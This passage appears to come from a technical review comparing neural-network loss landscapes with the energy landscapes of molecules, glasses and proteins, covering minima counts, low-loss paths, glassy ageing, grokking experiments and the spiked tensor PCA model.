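In *Perspective* (2017), the chemists Ballard, Das and colleagues searched loss surfaces for minima and transition states with the programs they used for molecules, and drew the results as disconnectivity graphs. Their loss included a penalty, λ times the sum of the squared weights, which discourages large weights.

One of their networks had one hidden layer and predicted which of four shapes a cluster of three atoms would settle into, given the starting distances between the atoms.

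| Hidden units | Weights, including thresholds | Minima found | Transition states found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 28 | 162 | 1,504 |
| 4 | 36 | 2,559 | 10,112 |
| 5 | 44 | 4,752 | 18,779 |
| 6 | 52 | 19,045 | 34,052 |

The number of minima grows quickly with network size, as it does when a molecule gains atoms. The ratio of transition states to minima falls from about 9 to about 2, whereas in molecules it normally rises with size. The searches probably missed many transition states in the larger networks, and if so, the graphs overstate some barriers.

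A larger network, with 10 hidden units and about 8,000 weights, learned to recognise handwritten digits from 1,000 images. Ballard and colleagues found 142 minima, joined by 643 direct connections. The graph was a single funnel with all the minima in a narrow range of loss, and graphs for other values of λ looked similar. Any two minima were, on average, about three transition states apart. The networks at these minima misclassified 13.3% to 16.2% of 10,000 new images.

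Surprisingly, a network with 8,000 weights had far fewer known minima than one with 52. A strong penalty removes minima, which may explain part of the difference, but a search in 8,000 dimensions can also easily miss some. The single funnel is therefore established only for the minima that the search reached.

Some fitting problems, unlike the digit network, have one minimum that is much better than the rest. When Ballard and colleagues fitted a product of two waves with five adjustable numbers to 100 noisy points, they found 89 minima. The best had an error about ten times lower than any other, so a search that stopped in one of the others would have failed.

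### Poor minima and spare units

In *The Loss Surface of XOR Artificial Neural Networks*, Mehta, Zhao and colleagues (2018) chose a problem small enough for a nearly complete search. The XOR of two bits is 1 if they differ and 0 if they are the same. No linear network can compute it, because a linear function's outputs for 00 and 11 have the same sum as its outputs for 01 and 10, while XOR requires sums of 0 and 2.

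The networks had one hidden layer of one to six units, giving 7 to 32 weights, and weight penalties λ from 10⁻¹ to 10⁻⁶. With the weakest penalty, networks with one or two hidden units had some minima that got XOR wrong. With three or more, every minimum fitted all four XOR cases except the one where all the weights are zero. That minimum exists for every network size and penalty, because the network is almost linear near zero, so small weights don't help it fit XOR and only add to the penalty.

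Strengthening the penalty merges minima with transition states until few minima are left. With six hidden units and λ = 10⁻², two remained besides the zero minimum. One used all six units, and the second used only three because all the weights of the remaining units had shrunk to zero.

Two hidden units are enough for XOR, but in a larger network the solution that uses only two is a saddle. Mehta and colleagues proved that any stationary point of a small network remains stationary when one adds a unit with zero weights. But the new unit may add a direction in which the loss decreases, so a minimum of the small network can become a saddle of the large one.

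Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli (2026), in *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape*, worked out how extra units remove poor minima in a larger problem. A student network with K hidden units learns to reproduce the outputs of a teacher network with M hidden ReLUs. They averaged the loss over unlimited data, so chance features of a training set played no part. The stationary points then depend only on the overlaps among the student's units and between the student's units and the teacher's, and a small set of exact equations locates these points.

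When K equals M, the student often fails, although it could copy the teacher perfectly. In the poor minima, some of its units point away from the teacher units they should match. The remaining units adjust to compensate, which holds the wrong units in place. The final losses cluster at separate levels, one for each number of wrong units. In 10,000 runs with M = 17, these levels remained visible when the student had one extra unit. With two extra units, nearly all runs ended close to zero loss.

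Poor local minima thus exist even in a network with one hidden layer and perfect data. In the p-spin picture, they are absent because the network is large, but here two spare units among 19 were enough to make them rare. Huang and colleagues don't claim that extra units always remove poor minima, because other families of them can persist in wider networks.

### Paths between trained networks

A trained network has many exact copies elsewhere on its loss surface. Swapping two hidden units, along with all their connections, changes the list of weights but not the output. If reversing the sign of a unit's input reverses the sign of its output, then reversing the signs of all the weights into and out of that unit also leaves the network's output unchanged. *Physics-Inspired Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (Niroomand and Wales, 2023) gives the number of copies for a layer of n such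 units as at least n! × 2ⁿ. The digit network, with 10 hidden units, therefore has at least 3.7 billion copies of every minimum.

A small example shows the barrier between two copies of a network. Suppose the network has one input x and sums the outputs of two ReLUs. With incoming weights 1 and −1 it computes |x| exactly, and so does the copy with weights −1 and 1. Halfway along the straight line between them, both weights are zero and the output is always zero. If the training inputs are 1 and −1, the mean squared error there is 1. A bent path can lower the barrier to 0.5 but no further, because the first weight has to pass through zero, and at that point the other ReLU can fit only one of the two inputs.

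Adding a third unit removes the barrier. In each step below, weight shifts gradually from one unit to an idle one, and the network computes |x| exactly throughout.

| Point on the path | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| After step 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| After step 2 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| After step 3 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

In 2018, groups led by Felix Draxler and Timur Garipov independently found low-loss paths between large image-recognition networks that had trained from different random starts. Draxler's group used a version of the elastic band method, which chemists use to find transition states. The loss was high along the straight line between two networks but stayed low along a suitable curve. Rowan and Murphy-Blanchard (2026), in *Visualizing the Loss Landscapes of Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, count such paths among the robust findings about loss surfaces.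 They suggest that training ends in large connected regions of low loss rather than in isolated minima. The review also reports that some practical problems have poor minima and that most curvatures at the end of training are close to zero.

Differences in the order of units explain part of the barrier on the straight line between two networks. The networks may have learned similar features but stored them in different units, as in the |x| example. In 2022 Samuel Ainsworth and colleagues reordered the units of one network to match another and found that the barrier between some wide networks nearly disappeared. Narrow networks still had a barrier after the reordering.

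Engineers use the same idea when they merge language models by averaging their weights. This often works for models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model, because their units are still in the same order and their weights have not moved far. Models pretrained separately generally cannot be averaged directly.

Recent work describes the loss landscape around a large language model as a basin. In 2025 Huanran Chen and colleagues reported that random changes to the weights hardly affect performance until they reach a certain size, when the model's abilities collapse, and that larger models tolerate bigger changes. The basin is wide in most directions but narrow in a few, where a small change does great damage. In a space of billions of dimensions, a random change almost never points close to one of these few directions, so tests with random changes make the basin look more uniform in width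 than it is.

Most of the evidence comes from networks that classify images. Rowan and Murphy-Blanchard looked for the same features in small networks that solve equations from physics, where the loss measures how badly the output violates the equation. They found many of these features, and the surface looked smooth and bowl-shaped near the solution.

### What "funnel" means for a network

Niroomand and Wales use "funnel" to mean a group of minima separated from the others by a high transition state. A loss surface has a single funnel if no high barrier divides its low minima into groups. This definition depends only on barriers, whereas a protein's funnel also leads to one particular structure, the native state.

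A network has no single structure equivalent to a protein's native state. Its best minimum has billions of copies and, in large networks, lies in a connected region of nearly equal loss. Folding theory uses Q to measure similarity to the native state, but an equivalent measure for networks would require choosing one copy as the reference. Two networks that compute the same function can also have very different weights. The stability gap therefore has no obvious counterpart, nor does the folding temperature at which one state becomes dominant.

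Networks at different minima can also behave differently. Ballard and colleagues found that the minima of the 142 networks trained to classify digits fell into groups, each with its own set of misclassified images, although the total error rates were almost the same. Correctly folded copies of a protein, by contrast, all do the same job. Training can also produce a useful network without reaching a minimum, so the lowest point matters less than it does for a molecule.

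The width of a low region of the loss surface may matter more than its depth. Rowan and Murphy-Blanchard describe an argument that training favours networks that do well on new data because these occupy a larger volume of the loss surface than equally low solutions that do badly. A similar effect of entropy draws a cooling cluster of 38 atoms into its wide icosahedral funnel, which leads to the wrong structure. In networks, wide regions seem to lead to good solutions, but low training loss alone does not guarantee good performance on new data.

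Spin-glass physics measures order with overlaps, and Pei finds no established counterpart of such an order parameter in neural networks. *A Spin Glass Characterization of Neural Networks* (Li, 2025) proposes one that can be computed for a single trained network. The method turns the network into a Hopfield network by treating neurons as spins and trained weights as their interactions, ignoring the direction in which signals normally flow. A simulation then draws 1,000 random states at each temperature and averages the size of the overlap between pairs of states.

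Li applied this to networks with three layers of 256 neurons. Unrelated states of 768 neurons have an average overlap of about 0.03. As the temperature fell, the overlap rose much higher in trained networks than in untrained ones, which suggests that training creates a few preferred patterns of activity. During training, the overlap began to rise only after the training loss and test accuracy had levelled off, so it reflects changes that don't show up in those two measures. When Li mislabelled some of the training examples, the overlap stayed high at higher temperatures and accuracy on new images fell.

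The measure describes a landscape of neuron activity patterns with the weights fixed, whereas the loss surface is defined over the weights, so the measure contains no information about barriers between different sets of weights. The simulated network also lets signals run both ways, unlike the real one, and a preferred pattern in the simulation may not occur when the real network processes an image.

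## Whether neural networks train like glasses, 2018 to 2026

Simulations of liquids with particle swaps showed that a list of minima and barriers does not determine how fast a system moves among them. Physicists who study glasses therefore measure the motion directly. They cool a sample suddenly, let it age, and record how far its particles move afterwards. In 2018 researchers began to run the same experiment on neural networks, tracking weights instead of particles.

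### Training noise as temperature

Simulations of glasses often model temperature with Langevin dynamics. Each coordinate moves downhill in energy and also receives random kicks, which are equally strong in all directions and at all places. Over a long time, this motion produces the Boltzmann distribution.

The random batches of stochastic gradient descent supply kicks of their own. With B examples in a batch, the strength of these kicks follows in a few steps:

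- The batch's gradient for one weight differs from the true gradient by a random error of variance σ²/B, where σ² is the variance of that gradient among single examples.
- A step multiplies the gradient by the learning rate η, so it adds η²σ²/B to the variance of the weight.
- If time t is the learning rate times the number of steps, it contains t/η steps, which together add tησ²/B.
- Langevin noise at temperature T adds 2Tt in the same time, so T = ησ²/2B.

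Doubling the learning rate or halving the batch size therefore doubles the effective temperature. But σ² differs from weight to weight and changes during training. Unlike the thermal noise of a glass in a heat bath, it can fall to zero. This happens with some loss functions once the network fits every example, because each example's gradient is then zero.

Kerr Winter and Janssen (2025), in *Glassy dynamics in deep neural networks*, avoided this problem by using stochastic gradient descent only to reach low loss quickly and adding Langevin noise for most of their measurements of motion. They defined the energy as the loss multiplied by the number of training examples, because a loss is an average over examples, while an energy is a sum. With 60,000 examples and T = 1, a set of weights becomes 2.7 times less likely when its loss rises by 1/60,000.

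### Displacement after different waiting times

In *Comparing Dynamics*, Baity-Jesi and colleagues (2018) trained four image-recognition networks with ordinary stochastic gradient descent. The smallest had about 60,000 weights, and the larger ones had 20 million or more. They saved the weights after a waiting time t_w and measured the displacement Δ, the average squared change of a weight over a further time t.

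For comparison, they calculated Δ for the spherical three-spin glass after a quench from infinite temperature to 0.5, which is cold enough for ageing. In this model, Δ equals 2(1 − C), where C is the overlap with the earlier configuration. Δ climbs quickly to a plateau at about 0.72, stays there longer for larger t_w, and then rises towards 2, the value for unrelated configurations.

The networks went through three stages:

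| Stage of training | Loss | Motion of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Early | Roughly constant | Much the same after every waiting time |
| Middle | Falls roughly in proportion to the logarithm of time | Ageing: the longer the wait, the slower the motion |
| Late | Close to zero | Diffusion, at a speed set by the training noise |

The networks resemble the glass in the middle stage of training, but later they reach the lowest possible loss and stop ageing, while the glass stays above its lowest energy and continues to age. The networks reach that loss far too quickly to have crossed barriers like those of the p-spin model. Ageing also appeared in a network with a single hidden layer of 10,000 units, which is similar to a design proven to have no barriers. Baity-Jesi and colleagues therefore attribute the slowing to the growing number of nearly flat directions.

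The conclusion that ageing stops depends on correcting for the training noise, which changes over time. The late curves for different waiting times t_w coincide only after each is divided by the noise strength at t_w. They coincided less well for some deeper networks, and Baity-Jesi and colleagues suspected that their estimate of the noise was too crude.

They then cut the hidden layer from 10,000 units to 10, and the loss on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, no longer reached zero. The displacement curves coincided at short times and separated later according to age, as in the spin glass. They conjectured that a phase transition separates large networks, which learn easily, from small ones, which behave like glasses.

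### Fitting all the data as unjamming

Packed grains have a transition of this kind, called jamming. In a simple model, soft spheres repel only when they overlap, and each overlap adds half its square to the energy. At low density the spheres can avoid all overlaps, so the lowest energy is zero and they have room to move. Above a critical density some overlaps are unavoidable, and the packing becomes rigid.

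Kerr Winter and Janssen chose a loss function of the same form. A training example with label y (+1 or −1) and network output f contributes ½ max(0, 1 − yf)² to the loss. For a label of +1, an output of 0.7 falls short by 0.3 and contributes 0.045, while an output of 1.4 contributes nothing. Each example corresponds to a pair of spheres, its shortfall to their overlap, and extra weights to extra room. A network that has no shortfall on any example is unjammed, and some of its weights can change without raising the loss.

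Their networks classified handwritten digits as odd or even, using 60,000 images, each reduced to ten numbers. Each network had six hidden layers of equal width, between 30 and 82 units, which gives 4,830 to 34,522 weights. They trained about 10,000 networks. As the number of weights increased, the final loss dropped from about 10⁻² to about 10⁻¹⁰ near 0.18 weights per image, or roughly 10,800 weights. Even above this point, some runs failed to reach zero loss, depending on their random start.

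They found a second transition when they added a weight penalty, λ/2 times the sum of the squared weights. With λ above about 0.03, every weight shrinks to zero, so the network outputs zero for every image and the loss is exactly 0.5. With a smaller λ, networks from different starts end in separate minima with losses around 0.1. Flattening a bowl-shaped energy added to a random landscape likewise takes the landscape from one minimum to many. Any positive penalty also removes the jamming transition, because the regions of zero loss are no longer flat.

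### Ageing without cages

Kerr Winter and Janssen studied how the weights of a trained network move under Langevin noise at a fixed temperature. They measured Q, the share of weights that had moved by less than a small distance ε, and recorded how long Q took to fall to 0.9.

| | 4,830 weights, λ = 0.01 | 4,830 weights, no penalty | 26,712 weights, no penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for Q to fall to 0.9, high temperature | Grows as 1/T | Grows as 1/T | Grows as 1/T |
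| The same, low temperature | Levels off | Levels off | Still grows as 1/T |
| Ageing at low temperature | Yes | Yes, but weaker | No |
| Plateau caused by caging | No | No | No |

Neither the small nor the large networks showed a glass transition. Cooling by 10% can nearly stop a liquid like ortho-terphenyl from flowing, but it lengthened the relaxation time of these networks by 11% at most. In the small networks, the relaxation time levels off because the slope of the loss surface moves the weights even without noise. The large networks lie on flat regions where only noise moves the weights, so their relaxation time grows in inverse proportion to the noise.

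Q decayed as t^(−0.48), and a simplified version of mode-coupling theory, a theory of glasses, predicts an exponent of −0.5. The match is weak evidence of glassy behavior, because weights that wander independently would also give −0.5. A random walk spreads over a distance that grows as √t, so the probability of finding a weight within ε of its starting point falls as t^(−0.5). Kerr Winter and Janssen also found an exponent of −0.48 in how the final overlap depends on temperature, but they traced it to the weight penalty.

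In a dense liquid, a particle's neighbours cage it for a while, which produces a plateau in its displacement. The networks' weights showed no such plateau. In small networks, the displacement did flatten briefly at low temperature, but it also did so at T = 0, where there are no random kicks to carry a weight out of a cage. Kerr Winter and Janssen suggest that a cage needs a typical size, whereas a basin on a loss surface may be far wider in some directions than in others.

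The small networks did age, moving more slowly after a wait of 150,000 steps than after 20,000, but this range is too narrow to test the power law of the p-spin model. The large networks did not age, which agrees with the late stage of the 2018 experiments. The small-network results agree less well, since the ten-unit network of Baity-Jesi and colleagues showed signs of trapping at short times. The two teams used different designs and kinds of noise, and either difference could explain the discrepancy.

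At low temperature the weights also split into fast and slow groups, as particles do in a cooling liquid. *Liquid and solid layers in a thermal deep learning machine* (2025) reports a related pattern across layers, with a liquid-like middle between solid-like outer layers. An average over all the weights can therefore hide large differences among them. Theorists have also begun to include ageing in the equations of training. *High-Dimensional Analysis of Gradient Flow for Extensive-Width Quadratic Neural Networks* (2026) splits the motion into a fast part that settles and a slow part whose memory lasts about as long as the system's age. This split is an assumption made to solve the equations, so it is not evidence that real networks age.

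### Grokking

In 2022 Alethea Power and colleagues reported a much more dramatic delay. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, on arithmetic with remainders. For example, 40 + 50 modulo 67 is 23, the remainder when 90 is divided by 67. The full addition table modulo 67 has 67² = 4,489 entries, and the network trains on some and is tested on the rest. It soon gets every training entry right while scoring near chance, about 1.5%, on the others. Long afterwards, with training accuracy still perfect, its test accuracy climbs to nearly 100%. This late generalisation is called grokking.

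Optimisation theory offers one explanation of late generalisation that does not rely on glassy dynamics. With a small weight penalty λ, gradient descent first fits the training data and then drifts along the region of low loss towards smaller weights, over a time proportional to 1/λ. If the solutions with smaller weights follow the general rule, the network generalises long after it fits the training data.

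Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?*, compared memorising to cooling a liquid so fast that it becomes a glass, and late generalisation to the glass's slow return to equilibrium. To test this, they measured the entropy of a one-layer transformer, defined as the logarithm of the volume of weight space with a given training loss and test accuracy. Their simulation keeps a running estimate of this entropy and steers away from combinations of loss and accuracy it has visited often, until it visits all of them equally. Each map of the entropy took tens of millions of updates.

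Zhang and colleagues mapped three tasks, two of which the network could learn. For those two, networks with high test accuracy filled most of the volume at low training loss. Ordinary training followed an L-shaped path, in which the training loss fell first and the test accuracy rose later. Zhang and colleagues found no dip in entropy or rise in loss along the second arm. They concluded that grokking is not a first-order phase transition, contrary to what Noa Rubin and colleagues had argued in 2023 from two-layer networks.

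Two further experiments support their account. When they held the overall size of the weights (the norm, or square root of the sum of squares) at 30, grokking largely disappeared and training stayed close to the equilibrium curve, as a slowly cooled liquid would. They also turned their sampling method into an optimiser, WanD, and a network trained with it generalised in about 2,000 steps with almost no delay. Its weights ended with a norm of about 175, so a network does not need small weights to generalise. This counts against drift towards smaller weights as a complete explanation of grokking.

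The map reduces all the weights to two numbers, loss and accuracy. Networks that match on both can still have very different weights, and the map would not show a barrier between them. For proteins, Best and colleagues checked that the fraction of native contacts was a good measure of progress across the barrier, but Zhang and colleagues did not run a comparable check on test accuracy. Their volumes also depend on the limits they imposed on the weights to keep the volumes finite. Finally, a slow process without a barrier is not necessarily glassy. Zhang and colleagues attribute the delay to the very small gradients at low training loss, which a single gentle slope would also produce.

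### Swapping weights

In *Tunneling the Loss Landscape*, Chan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) followed up by tracking the weights during grokking. They trained a one-layer transformer on x² + y modulo 67 and averaged 20 runs. The distance the weights moved in 20 epochs (passes through the training data) fell about a hundredfold during the first 100 epochs and about another hundredfold by the end of training.

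Chan and colleagues also copied a network at different ages, gave the copies tiny random disturbances, and trained them separately. Copies made at the start drifted apart, then stayed about the same distance from each other during memorisation, and separated further around the time the network generalised. Copies made after 100 or 1,000 epochs stayed almost identical for a long time. Chan and colleagues interpret this as the two-step relaxation and ageing of a glass. Kerr Winter and Janssen had found no two-step relaxation, but they compared a network with its own past rather than with a copy, and they trained on images rather than arithmetic.

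The shape of the path suggests a different interpretation, that the network was sliding down a gentle valley. During memorisation the weights moved in an almost straight line, whereas a particle rattling in a cage follows a tangled path. A network in such a valley would be expected to move in a straight line and slow down, and copies made later would also stay similar simply because they hardly move.

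Chan and colleagues then borrowed the swap algorithm that speeds up simulations of liquids. Whenever the path became too straight, they exchanged randomly chosen pairs of weights within a layer, about 1% at a time, and undid the exchange if the loss rose above its value at the start of training. The network generalised after about 650 epochs instead of 3,000, which is surprising because one would expect random swaps to destroy what it has learned.

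The result is weaker as evidence that the network behaves like a glass. Unlike swaps in a simulated liquid, these moves may change the equilibrium probabilities, and they may simply disturb the network strongly. Adding large random noise to the weights also made the network generalise sooner. Chan and colleagues leave open whether the method works beyond modular arithmetic. None of the experiments in this section used a network close in size to a large language model, which has billions of weights.

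### Noise-driven escape

Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, argue that a barrier does cause the delay and that training noise carries the network over it. Their main example is a linear network with three layers and only 170 weights, which can learn two features of its data, with strengths 0.9 and 0.8. If the network represents a feature of strength η with strength s, the feature adds

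½(s − η)² + (3β/2) s^(2/3)

to the loss, where β is the weight penalty. The first term is the error. In the second, each of the three layers has strength s^(1/3), so their squares add up to 3s^(2/3). When s is very small, the penalty rises faster than the error falls, so s = 0 is always a local minimum. If β is not too large, there is a second minimum at a useful value of s, with a barrier in between.

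A strong penalty was used to trap the network in a state where it had only the stronger feature. After β was reduced to 0.32, the network stayed in that state for about 5,500 epochs, then abruptly learned the second feature. Networks with ordinary random starting weights learned both features in about 10 epochs. The experiment shows that a trap can cause a long delay, but not that ordinary training falls into one.

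A second version came closer to grokking. With only 25 training examples, the test error stayed high for about 1,500 epochs and then dropped towards the training error. But a linear network cannot memorise noisy data, so its training error never reached zero, unlike in the arithmetic tasks.

If noise drives the escape, the logarithm of the escape time should increase linearly with B/η, the inverse of the effective temperature. It did so across five learning rates spanning a factor of ten (R² = 0.991). The slope implies a barrier of 0.15 ± 0.05, but Ersoy and Wiesner calculate that the lowest path over the barrier rises by only 0.003. They attribute the fiftyfold difference to the entropy of the other 169 directions.

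That explanation does not work, because entropy in their escape formula multiplies the time by a factor that does not depend on temperature. It moves the line up or down without changing its slope. The figure of 0.003 is also doubtful. For β = 0.32 and η = 0.8, the loss formula above has its saddle at s ≈ 0.09 and a barrier of about 0.028, so the difference is closer to fivefold. By the same formula, the state without the weaker feature has the lower total loss whenever β exceeds about 0.295, so at 0.32 the supposedly trapped network should already have been in its best state. Part of the remaining difference may come from the temperature, which Ersoy and Wiesner estimated from the noise in all the weights together. The noise along the escape route could be much weaker.

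The larger problem for the escape theory is that grokking does not need training noise. Zhang and colleagues trained on all the examples at every step, which removes the noise from random batches, and their transformers still generalised late. Under the escape theory, the delay would be infinite without noise (zero temperature). Chan and colleagues found that added noise shortens the delay, which is consistent with both theories.

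### Testing for a sharp transition

A phase transition, unlike a gradual change, becomes sharper as a system grows. In *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested for this sharpening by training the same two-layer transformer on addition modulo p, using the prime p as the system size and varying it from 53 to 397. They also varied the share of the addition table used for training and ran 50 random starts at each setting.

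Their order parameter measures how far the network's internal activity is concentrated in a few patterns. It is the logarithm of the variance along the five strongest directions divided by the variance along all the others. From its values m across the 50 starts they calculated

U = 1 − ⟨m⁴⟩/(3⟨m²⟩²).

At a true transition, the curves of U for different sizes should cross at the same point. They crossed at training shares of about 0.39 in a first set of runs and 0.42 in a denser second set. The variation among starts peaked near the crossing, and the peak kept growing with p. A power law fitted this growth better than a curve that levels off, by 16.8 on the Akaike information criterion, or odds of about 4,400 to 1. But the comparison covers only one formula for a gradual change, and Bi and colleagues could not establish whether the transition is first-order.

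They conclude that a transition explains their data better than glassy slowing alone. This conflicts less with Zhang and colleagues' results than it seems to, because the two groups varied different things. Zhang and colleagues mapped networks trained on half of the table, which is above the crossing, and a network could have no barrier there and still change sharply as the amount of data falls.

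Time may also affect the position of the crossing, because Bi and colleagues stopped every run after at most 40,000 steps. Opus and Lu (2026), in *An Exploratory Replica-Overlap Probe of the Grokking Transition*, give a reason to suspect this. They trained 16 transformers at each of three training shares on addition modulo 113, for up to 40,000 epochs:

| Share of table used for training | Networks that generalised | When test accuracy first reached 50% |
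|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0 of 16 | Not within 40,000 epochs |
| 30% | 11 of 16 | Epochs 28,861 to 37,838 |
| 40% | 16 of 16 | Epoch 9,899 on average |

The delay seems to lengthen as the data shrink, so a boundary between success and failure could just be the point where the delay exceeds the time limit. But each share used only one random choice of training entries, so the differences may partly reflect those choices.

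Opus and Lu mainly looked for replica symmetry breaking, by comparing the overlaps between independently trained networks before and after grokking. This requires reordering the hidden units of one network to match another. Their program reordered the weights but not the corresponding thresholds, which changed what the network computed, and they declared the result undetermined. The spread of the overlaps grew about 5.6-fold, but the faulty reordering could have produced or hidden such a change. A simpler comparison is still valid because it needs no reordering. At a share of 40%, pairs of networks that had only memorised agreed on 2.3% of the test entries, and after grokking they agreed on all of them. Opus and Lu point out that perfect accuracy guarantees this agreement, so it is not evidence about the structure of the loss surface.

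Repeating Bi and colleagues' test with a limit of 400,000 steps would show whether the crossing depends on training time. If it stayed near 0.4, the case for a transition would be much stronger. If it moved to smaller shares, the boundary would resemble the kinetic glass temperature of the model protein chains, which depends on how long one waits.

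## Learning problems with a planted solution, 2014 to 2026

In a planted problem, a theorist picks the correct answer, generates data from it, and adds noise. Researchers can then measure a network's progress toward that answer, much as they use native contacts to track a protein's folding. They cannot do this in most learning problems, because nobody knows in advance which weights are right. The landscape of a planted problem has one special configuration among many that have low energy only by chance, as Bryngelson and Wolynes described for a natural protein.

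### A planted state among random energies

The simplest planted problem is Derrida's random energy model with one of its 2^N states, chosen at random, lowered to energy −δE. The other states have independent random energies. The formula that links δE to T_f/T_g in proteins applies unchanged, with S₀ = N ln 2. For 100 spins and T_f/T_g = 1.6, the lowest random energy is about −83J and the planted state's energy is about −93J. Below T_f, the planted state is by far the most probable.

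A system that flips one spin at a time will almost never find the planted state. Neighbouring states still have unrelated energies, so the search has no more guidance than in Derrida's original model and takes about 2¹⁰⁰, or 10³⁰, flips. Making the planted state deeper raises T_f but does not shorten the search. The system also gets stuck long before it comes near the planted state. According to *Glasses, replicas and all that*, a system that starts in a random state needs a time exponential in N just to lower its energy per spin noticeably.

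The same gap works much better in a chain. *Simple models of protein folding and of non-conventional drug design* credits Shakhnovich with showing that one can find good folders by looking for sequences with a large gap. Such a sequence folds because shapes that share contacts also have similar energies. Without that correlation, a stability gap produces a flat "golf course" landscape with a single hole instead of a funnel.

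The planted model also describes communication over a noisy line. *Statistical Mechanics and error-correction Codes* treats a message as the planted state and the noise as the source of the random energies. The receiver decodes by finding the lowest state. In the limit where the model becomes a random energy model, the code is ideal, meaning that it is free of errors at every rate below the capacity of the line. The message is then identifiable, but a receiver with no better method than trying every message would need exponential time, which makes decoding impractical.

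Low-energy states are easier to find when the energies of different states are correlated. In *The algorithmic hardness threshold for continuous random energy models*, Addario-Berry and Maillard (2018) studied an extension of Derrida's 1985 random energy model in which states in the same group have similar energies. A greedy search finds states down to a threshold energy in time proportional to the system size N, but finding states below that threshold is hard. The model has no planted solution, so the low-energy states found by the search don't reveal a hidden answer.

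A search can be guided towards a particular state only if nearby states share some of its low energy. One way to arrange this is to add a term −λN mᵖ to the energy, where m is the overlap with the answer and λ sets the strength. *Comment on "Phase Diagram of the Random Energy Model"* discusses a random energy model with a term of this kind. A larger p makes the low-energy region around the answer narrower. At an overlap of 0.9, the term lowers the energy by 73% of its full amount if p is 3, 35% if p is 10, and 0.003% if p is 100.

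### The spiked tensor model

Montanari and Richard (2014), in *A statistical model for tensor PCA*, turned this idea into a learning problem. The answer is a list v of N numbers whose squares add up to N. For p = 3, the data are a three-dimensional table, or tensor, with one entry for every triple of positions:

Yᵢⱼₖ = (λ/N) vᵢ vⱼ vₖ + noise,

where the noise in each entry has a standard deviation of 1. With N = 10,000 and λ = 1, the signal in a typical entry is about ten thousand times smaller than the noise, but there are 10¹² entries. The energy of a guess x, whose squares also add up to N, is

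E(x) = −(1/N) Σ Yᵢⱼₖ xᵢ xⱼ xₖ = (random part) − λN m³,

where m = Σ vᵢxᵢ/N. The random part is the energy of the spherical three-spin glass, multiplied by √2 compared with the earlier formula. Its lowest value is therefore −1.657N instead of −1.172N. For general p the planted term is −λN mᵖ.

The pull towards the answer is the rate at which the planted energy falls as m grows, pλN m^(p−1). A random start has an overlap of about 1/√N with the answer, or 0.01 when N is 10,000. At that overlap the pull is 1% of its value at m = 1 if p = 2, 0.01% if p = 3, and 0.0001% if p = 4. Nearly all random starts lie in a narrow band around m = 0, which researchers call the equator, with the answer at the north pole.

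Heat makes matters worse, because there are far more configurations near the equator than anywhere else. Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2018), in *Algorithmic thresholds for tensor PCA*, describe the competition with a simple equation for Langevin dynamics at temperature T. If one ignores the random part of the energy and m is small,

dm/dt ≈ pλ m^(p−1)/T − m.

The last term is the entropy, which pulls the system back to the equator. The overlap grows only if pλ m^(p−2) exceeds T. For p = 2 this condition doesn't depend on the overlap, so a fixed λ is enough at any system size. For p = 3, starting from m = 1/√N, the overlap grows only if λ exceeds about T√N/3.

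### Identifying the answer and finding it

With unlimited computing time, one could examine every guess and choose the one with the lowest energy. For p = 3, Montanari and Richard's results imply that this works when λ is above about 1.66 and that no method is accurate when λ is below about 0.32. Jagannath, Lopatto and Miolane found the exact threshold in *Statistical thresholds for Tensor PCA* (2018). Their formula gives 1.207 for p = 3, and they calculate 1.405 for p = 4.

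At the threshold, the overlap of the best guess jumps from 0 to 0.80 for p = 3, so the lowest minimum is close to the answer but not at it. Only about −0.62N of its energy of −1.657N comes from the planted term, and the rest comes from fitting the noise. The jump resembles the first-order transition between the unfolded and folded states of a protein. As in that transition, the new state exists before it becomes the most stable. Between λ = 1.155 and 1.207, there is already a separate minimum near the answer, but unrelated minima lie lower.

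The table shows the thresholds for p = 3. Ben Arous and colleagues point out that M independent noisy copies of the data are equivalent to one copy with λ multiplied by √M, so the last column gives the number of copies needed if each has λ = 1. The last two rows omit constant factors.

| What becomes possible | λ | λ for N = 10,000 | Copies of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate minimum exists near the answer | 1.155 | 1.155 | 2 |
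| That minimum is the lowest, so an exhaustive search succeeds | 1.207 | 1.207 | 2 |
| The best known fast methods succeed | N^(1/4) | 10 | 100 |
| Descent from a random start succeeds | N^(1/2) | 100 | 10,000 |

For general p, the exponents in the last two rows are (p − 2)/4 and (p − 2)/2. The fast methods use all the data at once. Tensor unfolding, for example, rearranges the entries into a matrix as close to square as possible and computes its strongest direction. Montanari and Richard proved only weaker bounds for both rows. They derived these exponents heuristically, and later proofs confirmed them for some methods. Most researchers believe that no fast method works below the threshold in the third row, but nobody has proved it.

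Ben Arous and colleagues proved that, above the last threshold, both Langevin dynamics and gradient descent reach the answer in a time that does not grow with N. This requires starting on the same side of the equator as the answer, as half of all random starts do. They also proved that, below the threshold, Langevin dynamics fails to reach the answer in any practical length of time if it starts from a sample of the noise landscape at high temperature. They conjectured the same for completely random starts.

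They argue that the failure has little to do with bad minima. Below the same threshold, a system at a fixed temperature still takes exponential time to leave the equator even when the noise is removed entirely and the landscape slopes smoothly with no traps. A protein chain on a smooth golf-course landscape has the same problem.

Das and Schramm (2026), in *Averaged Annealed Markov Chains Achieve the Algorithmic Threshold for Tensor PCA*, showed that Langevin dynamics can nevertheless match the best fast methods if it gets some help. For odd p, their procedure has two stages:

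- The system first runs at high temperature from a random start, and the computer records its average position. At any one point the noise swamps the slope towards the answer. Over a long run the noise largely cancels and a weak bias towards the answer remains.
- The average, stretched to the correct length, becomes the starting point for a second run at low temperature. With λ = N^(1/4), an overlap of about N^(−1/4) is enough to escape the equator. For N = 10,000 that is 0.1, ten times the overlap of a random start.

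For even p, the plain average contains no information because the answer and its mirror image are equally good, so Das and Schramm use the average of products of coordinates. The proof shows what is possible in principle, but the guaranteed running time for p = 3 is around N⁴, or 10¹⁶ units of time for N = 10,000. A molecule could not use this method either, because it has no record of its average position.

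### Where the bad minima are

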